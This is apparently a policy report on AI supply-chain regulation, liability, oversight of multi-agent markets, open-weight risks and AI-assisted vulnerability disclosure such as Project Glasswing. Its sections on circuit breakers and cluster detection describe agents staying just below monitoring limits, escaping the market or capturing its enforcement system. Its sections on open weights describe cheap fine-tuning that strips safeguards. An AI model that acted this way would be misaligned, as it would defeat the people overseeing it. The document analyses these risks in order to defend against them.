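A has few obligations under the EU AI Act because its model is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk. The Act therefore doesn't require A to test for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free, open models below that threshold may also skip most of the documentation other developers must provide.

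F's duties depend on what it uses the system for. The Act's main rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and testing clients' networks for flaws isn't among them. If F adapts the same system to run a water company's pumps, the system becomes high-risk, and F must manage its risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The Act therefore requires more of F for running pumps than for running software that can break into networks.

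Under the EU AI Act, a company also takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies someone else's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Jordan Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). None of this binds F yet. After amendments in 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026).

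California's SB 53 imposes no duties on any of the six. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and A used less than a tenth of that. Even if A had crossed the threshold, only A would have had duties. General law fills some of the gap. F would commit a crime by attacking a network without permission, and a victim could sue any of the others for negligence.

### The one-third rule

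B could in principle become the legal provider of a new model. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes the basic test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as a rough indicator. It presumes a significant change if the modification took more than one-third as much compute as the original training:

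8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

B used 8 × 10²² FLOP and would have to use about 33 times as much to reach the threshold. The hundred chips that could do B's fine-tuning in a little over three weeks would need about two years to reach it.

B becomes a provider if it doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it. In that case, the law firm Freshfields explains, the Commission sets the threshold at one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others. A's model is in the second group, so the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and B is well over it. B would be exempt for the same work if A published its figure.

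B would take on few duties by becoming a provider. For a model like A's, B would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. Anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on heavier duties, but only if the modification uses at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the chips in the earlier example, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, that much computation would cost almost $5 million.

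Harmful changes can be much cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the open model from Z.ai (Zhipu). At the same invented price, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute B would need to pass the one-third threshold for A's model. Several companies could also modify the model in turn. If five each added 10% of A's compute, the total would be 50%, but none would have passed the threshold alone.

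The Commission could treat a small modification as significant under the basic test. However, according to its FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute, so B has good reason to think itself exempt. The rule spares thousands of harmless fine-tuners a lot of paperwork, but it is close to useless for finding dangerous modifications.

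### Agreements along the chain

If the system is high-risk, Article 25 of the Act requires F to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that F needs to comply with the law. For example, D might have to explain when its scanner gives false results. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says this requirement is meant to ensure that a provider who relies on other companies' parts can meet its own obligations.

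C is exempt because it releases its scaffold under an open-source licence. Recital 89, an explanatory passage in the Act, only encourages programmers like C to document their work. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so A and B would each need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on their weights. Most of those companies download the weights without either developer knowing who they are. A and B could publish standard terms beside the download, but they would not learn what D's tools add.

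The article also doesn't require F to tell A, B and D what the assembled system can do, even though they must help F understand their parts. If F discovers that A's model becomes dangerous when connected to D's scanner, A and D, the companies best placed to change those parts, may never find out.

A supplier can push responsibility further down the chain by clearly excluding the EU market. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) normally treats whoever first supplies a model as its provider. But if the supplier has excluded the EU, an integrator who puts the model into a system sold there becomes the model's provider and owes documentation about training it never saw.

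### Paying for harm with many contributors

Suppose F's system strays outside a client's network and does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers. A court finds F 60% to blame, B 20%, and A and D 10% each. If each pays only its own share, F owes $6 million. But F has only $200,000, so the hospital recovers $4.2 million.

Under joint and several liability, the hospital can claim the full $10 million from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. This is better for the hospital, but A might end up paying $6.8 million for a tenth of the blame, and a company that expects such bills may stop publishing models.

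Lawmakers could instead make the operator pay for harm regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance. This rule is simple, puts the cost on the party that knows the most, and would give insurers a reason to refuse cover to reckless operators. But it does little to make anyone else careful.

B's position illustrates the problem. Say B could spend $30,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. Society would save $100,000 on average, so B should do it. B will do it for financial reasons only if

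*s* × 0.01 × $10 million > $30,000,

where *s* is the share of the damage that B expects to pay. That requires a share above 30%. With 20%, B saves only $20,000 and skips the safeguard. If the operator pays for everything, B saves nothing. As more companies contribute to a system, their shares tend to shrink, and so does each one's reason to be careful. F could pay B to add the safeguard, provided that F knows it exists.

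The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product or component without proving carelessness. C would probably not be liable under it, because the directive doesn't cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital would have to rely on other law.

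Tomašev and colleagues look to corporate law as a model for groups of agents, because it can hold a company liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. The analogy works best for a stable group with its own money. If a hundred agents with different owners cooperate for one afternoon, they have no shared bank account for a court to seize.

### Four layers of protection for agents that meet

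In the invented chain, F chose every part, but Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork hypothesis, are more concerned with agents that find each other. They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection.

Market design sets the rules of exchange between agents. Agents can reach the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways, and a person approves important actions. An agent registered as a data analyst can't use tools reserved for agents that run code. Agents also pay for harm they cause others. For instance, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee because it makes searches worse for everyone.

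An agent may have to deposit money before doing high-stakes work, and it loses the deposit if it behaves maliciously. If cheating would bring in $1 million and overseers catch one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed $5 million to make cheating unprofitable, which few small companies could afford.

To meet minimum safety requirements, each agent must resist manipulation by other agents and run inside its own container, and overseers must be able to stop it. The system must also track every task an agent delegates, because those tasks may continue after the agent is stopped. Monitoring adds live risk indicators, people with authority to intervene, and repeated attempts to break the market's defenses as a test. Regulation from outside the market adds liability, technical standards, insurance and international agreements.

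Using several layers can help because they may fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently missed 20% of dangerous events, all four would miss only 0.16% (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). But one cause could defeat several layers at once. For example, an agent that gets out of the market also escapes the market's fees, gateways and most of its monitoring.

Tomašev and colleagues recognize that the agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, but every channel for doing so is also a possible escape route. Human approval doesn't scale well. If 10,000 agents each make one request an hour and each request takes a minute to check, about 167 people must be reviewing at all times. The framework is a proposal, and developers have yet to build many of its parts.

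### Identity, records, circuit breakers and clusters

An agent's owner would have to prove their identity and register a cryptographic key for the agent before it could enter the market. The agent would sign its messages with a matching secret key, and anyone could check the signatures against the register. Agents that create other agents would have to register them too. If an agent did harm, investigators could trace it to a person or company and cancel its key.

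Thieves can steal keys, and front companies can register agents, much as such companies bought drones for the Islamic State. Verifying an agent's owner lets other users know whom to sue, but it doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

Payment companies have begun to use parts of this idea. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign a cryptographic "mandate" that records what an agent may buy for them. Visa followed in October with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Both are designed for purchases, so they would give investigators little help with an agent that never buys anything.

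Tamper-proof records would cover every transaction and important decision. The usual method links each entry to the one before it with a fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one letter of an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who holds the only copy could still rewrite an entry and recalculate the fingerprints from that point on, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent fingerprints.

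The method can show that nobody altered a log entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true. It also misses anything agents do outside the exchanges it records. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face from communicating with each other, so a log of their authorized exchanges would have been empty even while they cooperated.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but that rule takes effect as late as the others, and technical standards are behind schedule. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, the one on quality management.

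A circuit breaker interrupts activity that suddenly looks abnormal. It might respond to a jump in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power, or a burst of newly made tools. Responses range from raising fees or slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity until someone has investigated.

Agents can learn to stay just below a known limit. If the breaker trips at 1,000 calls a minute, an agent can make 990, or ten agents can make 900 each. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest limits that change and stay secret, as financial auditors keep some of their checks secret. But this would make it harder for honest businesses to avoid unexpected shutdowns.

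Cluster detection means looking for a group of agents whose problem-solving ability jumps while they gather resources and coordinate more closely. Overseers could examine such a group and, if necessary, quarantine it. But the methods come from research on human social networks, and agents, unlike people, can copy themselves. They can also be deleted and restarted under new names or act through sub-agents, so a stable group might look like a series of unrelated agents.

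Screening for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. In a network with 100,000 stable groups, ten of them dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous groups and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag nine dangerous groups and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Examining every flagged group might be feasible, but automatically quarantining them all would disrupt the roughly 1,000 legitimate groups.

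### What hosts can do about open weights

EU law gives websites that host models for download a small role, though they are a natural place to intervene. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the provider. A host can still remove a model, require users to identify themselves, or label each model with the models it was derived from. Light fine-tuning barely changes most weights, so a host could often recognize a renamed copy by comparing the files.

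None of this affects copies that people already have. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can download a model once, alter and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

A company that runs open models for paying customers can filter requests and close accounts, even though the weights are public. Niels Provos used such a service to run GLM 5.1, which is too large for an ordinary workstation. Duties on such companies would therefore affect many integrators who want the strongest open models, but not those who own enough hardware or can manage with a small model.

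Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to resist simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat this defense and a similar one.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, took a different approach and removed text about dangerous biology before training began. Its models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. That is a real improvement, although the computing required for an attack of that size is small:

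6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That would cost about $17 at the invented chip price used earlier. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text may be harder than paying for the chips.

The study also found that the models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An integrator could therefore use such a tool to restore some of the knowledge the developer had removed from the weights. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because exploiting code takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

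### Barring Chinese models from federal work

The House committees published their report on November 20, 2026. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). A June 2025 bill would have barred federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025).

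The committees worry about dependence as well as security. They point out that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Chinese telecom equipment that small carriers had bought because it was cheap and worked. Replacing models now, before more companies rely on them, would probably cost less.

The ban is a poorly targeted response to dangerous capabilities. It would not reach criminals, who don't bid for federal contracts, and an American open model with the same abilities would remain legal. Contractors would also lose access to better tools. By Raschka's December figures, a contractor limited to open models would fall another 84 days behind. The committees acknowledged in July that American companies may choose Chinese models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use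 of Chinese AI*, 2026).

Their proposal for an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product, would be more useful for assembled capabilities. F's list could name A's model, B's modification, C's scaffold and D's tools. If researchers later found one of them dangerous, F's customers could quickly check whether they were affected. The list could still miss an unmarked derivative of A's model, and someone who builds an attack system won't publish a list.

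### Cost, surveillance and moving abroad

Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost. The Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act costs an additional €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. For one such system, that is about 5% to 8% of annual revenue for a start-up earning €500,000, but less than 0.01% for a company earning €500 million. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 amendments mainly gave companies more time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

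Lawmakers could reduce the burden by basing duties on what a system can do instead of the field in which it is used. A small firm that sorts job applications would then have fewer duties, while one that sells a system for writing exploits would have more. But a small firm would first need a cheap, reliable way to find out whether its system has dangerous capabilities, and even the best tests still miss some.

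A complete record of what agents do would also reveal what their owners do, including their business plans and medical questions. An owner can partly solve this by keeping the log private and publishing only its fingerprints, which a court can later use to check whether the log is genuine. But to detect clusters live, an observer has to see who is communicating and preferably what about. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a powerful company, or even the agents themselves, could capture the central system that enforces the rules.

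The AI Act applies to companies that supply models in the EU wherever they are based, so moving abroad does not by itself exempt a seller. Many foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. These rules give regulators some influence over anyone who wants European customers, but almost none over an attacker in another country or a developer who posts weights online and never plans to sell in Europe. Popular open models also cross borders easily. In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a US government commission on China.

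Restrictions on open models also limit what defenders and researchers can do. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and an academic can examine its weights. Removing GLM 5.1 from every host would have little effect on attackers who had already downloaded it, but the next researcher who wanted to look for flaws as Provos did would need another model.

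## Preparing for capabilities whose source is unknown

A hospital that has already fixed the flaw an attacker wants to use can stop the attack without knowing whether the attacker is using a downloaded model such as GLM 5.1, an illegally resold frontier account or a thousand cooperating agents. Preparing for capabilities whose source is unknown means watching for dangerous capabilities wherever they appear, giving defenders time to respond, and limiting the harm from attacks that still succeed.

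The current plan for defending against AI hacking relies on frontier developers' lead. A developer discovers an ability while testing a new model and reports it to a government or to the makers of the software at risk. Defenders get access to the model before the public does and try to fix the most important software flaws before open models catch up, which has recently taken months. The plan works the same way whoever the attackers are. But it fails if a criminal group gets the ability first, because criminals have no reason to warn anyone.

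### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first large trial of this plan on April 7. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source projects for flaws.

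Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and said it would report publicly within 90 days.

Results published on May 22 showed that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But when reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they agreed with that rating for 62%. If the same share held for the 10,000, about 6,000 would still be rated high or critical.

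Outsiders can follow the open-source work best, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can later check the details against the fingerprint.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
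| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had to sort real flaws from false alarms.

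VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to a status label in Anthropic's records. The larger figure includes every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen runs his own smaller scanning project, so neither is disinterested.

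VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because attackers have less use for a flaw that defenders fixed early.

VulnCheck's figures for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, are more damaging. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The 94% accuracy implied by the table covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so the two results are compatible. Cornelißen reports that curl's maintainers, facing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, now accept reports of low or medium severity only if they are filed publicly. Attackers can therefore read about these flaws as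 soon as the maintainers do.

### Who gets the head start

Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

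Starting with large suppliers makes sense because their fixes protect everyone who installs them. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if nobody at the clinic has used Mythos Preview. But the clinic still needs someone to install the update, and it may depend on an old scanner or a custom booking system that no member maintains.

Restricted access leaves out most of these smaller defenders. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the first 200 or so members made up 0.1%. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

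Giving everyone the model would help attackers too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a compromise: security products run the model in the background, and customers receive only a result, such as a suggested patch, and can't ask the product to write an attack. In October Anthropic also introduced three levels of access for security professionals it has vetted. Similarly, OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

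### Repair has to be faster than spread

Early access protects people from a particular flaw only if

*r* + *f* + *i* < *L*,

where *r* is the time from discovering the flaw to reporting it, *f* the time to write a fix, *i* the time users take to install it, and *L* the time until attackers can find and exploit the flaw themselves.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by September 29 its researchers had reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build complete attacks. That puts *L* at no more than about 25 weeks for flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit. In May, Anthropic said that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would leave up to about 23 weeks for reporting and installation, plenty of time if the maintainer starts on the flaw promptly.

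Most flaws have to wait for a fix, though. Even if all 629 open-source fixes came after the April launch, maintainers released only about 90 a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years, without counting new ones. This estimate is too high, because some reports are wrong or duplicates, maintainers may have repaired some flaws quietly, and many reports are recent. But even if only a quarter needed a fix, the work would take a year, about twice as long as GLM-5.3 took to appear.

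Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. These customers had paid staff and didn't have to wait for an outside project to respond. Open-source projects have too few people to check reports and approve repairs, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

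Most of the funding has come as credits rather than cash. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in credits for its model as in cash for open-source groups. A further $35 million for open-source security, announced in August, is also in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a volunteer still has to find time to review it.

Publishing a fix creates another problem because attackers can work backwards from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in Epoch AI's test. By convention, security researchers wait about 45 days after a patch before describing the flaw in detail. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such periods of secrecy are less useful because agents can build attacks from public clues. Once the fix is public, *L* may shrink to days for anyone who hasn't installed it.

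### The cryptography disclosure

Sometimes a fix already exists but takes years to install. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret keys and check signatures online. Common versions, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers but that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore issued post-quantum standards based on different mathematics.

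On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used online while testing unreleased models. Better programming won't remove such flaws. The companies said their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

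The US government learned of the discovery first. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies backed faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency called the discovery new and valid, and said that it concerned algorithms in current use.

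This order has a drawback, since the NSA protects American systems but also gathers foreign intelligence, which a weakness in encryption could help it do. It publicly called for repairs, which suggests that it put defense first in this case, but outsiders can't tell what else it did with the information.

Releasing only part of the story also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the advisory to that research, so a reader might have concluded that the new standards were the problem. The December 5 statement said that the two were unrelated. In the meantime, experts were telling businesses to stay calm but adopt the new algorithms quickly, as *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption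 warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported.

The government had already brought its own deadline forward because of quantum computers. According to Otto, an executive order had moved it from 2035 to 2030. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives 2030 or 2031 for high-value systems, depending on their use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

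In the earlier inequality, *f* is close to zero here because the standards are ready, while *i* may be several years. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If that information must stay secret for *s* years after the migration, the condition tightens to *i* + *s* < *L*. With a three-year migration and medical records that must stay private for ten years after it, the condition holds only if attackers need more than 13 years.

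Withholding the methods should lengthen *L*, but two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too. Rivals also learn from the warning that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. That detail narrows rivals' search, but a vaguer warning would have persuaded fewer organizations to hurry.

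In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green responded that the middle of a migration is the best time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026). In later work on the new standards, Anthropic found no practical break but became somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run, which makes Green's exception harder to ignore. Organizations that make their algorithms easy to replace will be better prepared if they have to migrate again.

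### Why biology is harder

A programmer can write one fix and send it to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly, and the first emergency authorizations, in Britain and the United States, still came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Most of the world waited longer. A six-month lead over open models would have run out before the first authorization.

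Laboratory work slows attackers too, so *L* is longer than the models' release dates suggest. But early access helps defenders less in biology than in software, where a company that learns of a flaw can remove it. A health agency that learns how to make a virus deadlier can't change the bodies of the people at risk. Sharing the details with more laboratories may speed up a treatment, but it also lets more people learn how to make the virus deadlier.

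The most useful preparations work against many pathogens, including ones nobody has thought of. Examples include cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine wastewater testing. These take years to put in place, so governments would have to start before any developer reported a dangerous ability.

### The case for resilience and its limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on those improvements. They also want institutions to reform.

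Glasswing supports the part about organizations, because Mythos Preview could find flaws far faster than people could check and repair them. More reviewers might have helped defenders more than a better model. But organizational slowness is little comfort if it mostly affects defenders, since a hospital may need months to approve an update while a criminal group can adopt a new tool in an afternoon.

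Some defenses help even when a flaw isn't fixed in time. Anthropic recommends multi-factor login, secure default settings and thorough logs for this reason. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that intelligence agencies gave similar advice in a joint statement that named no AI company. They told boards to make sure their defenses would work during a real incident. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack it failed to prevent, whichever model the attacker used.

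However, resilience is not enough protection against every capability. Deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be reversed the way lost files can be restored from backups, and even half as many deaths would be a catastrophe. For harm on that scale, limiting the spread of the capability is very valuable even if the controls are imperfect.

Relying on resilience could also give developers an excuse for weak controls. A company that expects others to strengthen their defenses may release a model sooner, keep the revenue and leave hospitals to pay for the extra security. Yet defenders often have time to prepare only because a developer held something back. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, *L* would have been zero for every flaw the model could exploit. Anyone who stole the models behind the cryptographic discoveries could also cut that lead short. Both companies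 say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

A developer could delay the release of a model's hacking abilities until enough of the software flaws it found had been repaired. For example, it could restrict those abilities until maintainers had fixed 80% of the severe flaws and most users had installed the updates. Slow repairs would then delay the developer's own product, which would give it a reason to pay for maintainers' time. Rivals could release first, however, so the condition would work better as a rule for all frontier developers than as one company's promise. Even then, a developer not covered by the rule could publish the weights of a comparable model before the repairs were finished.
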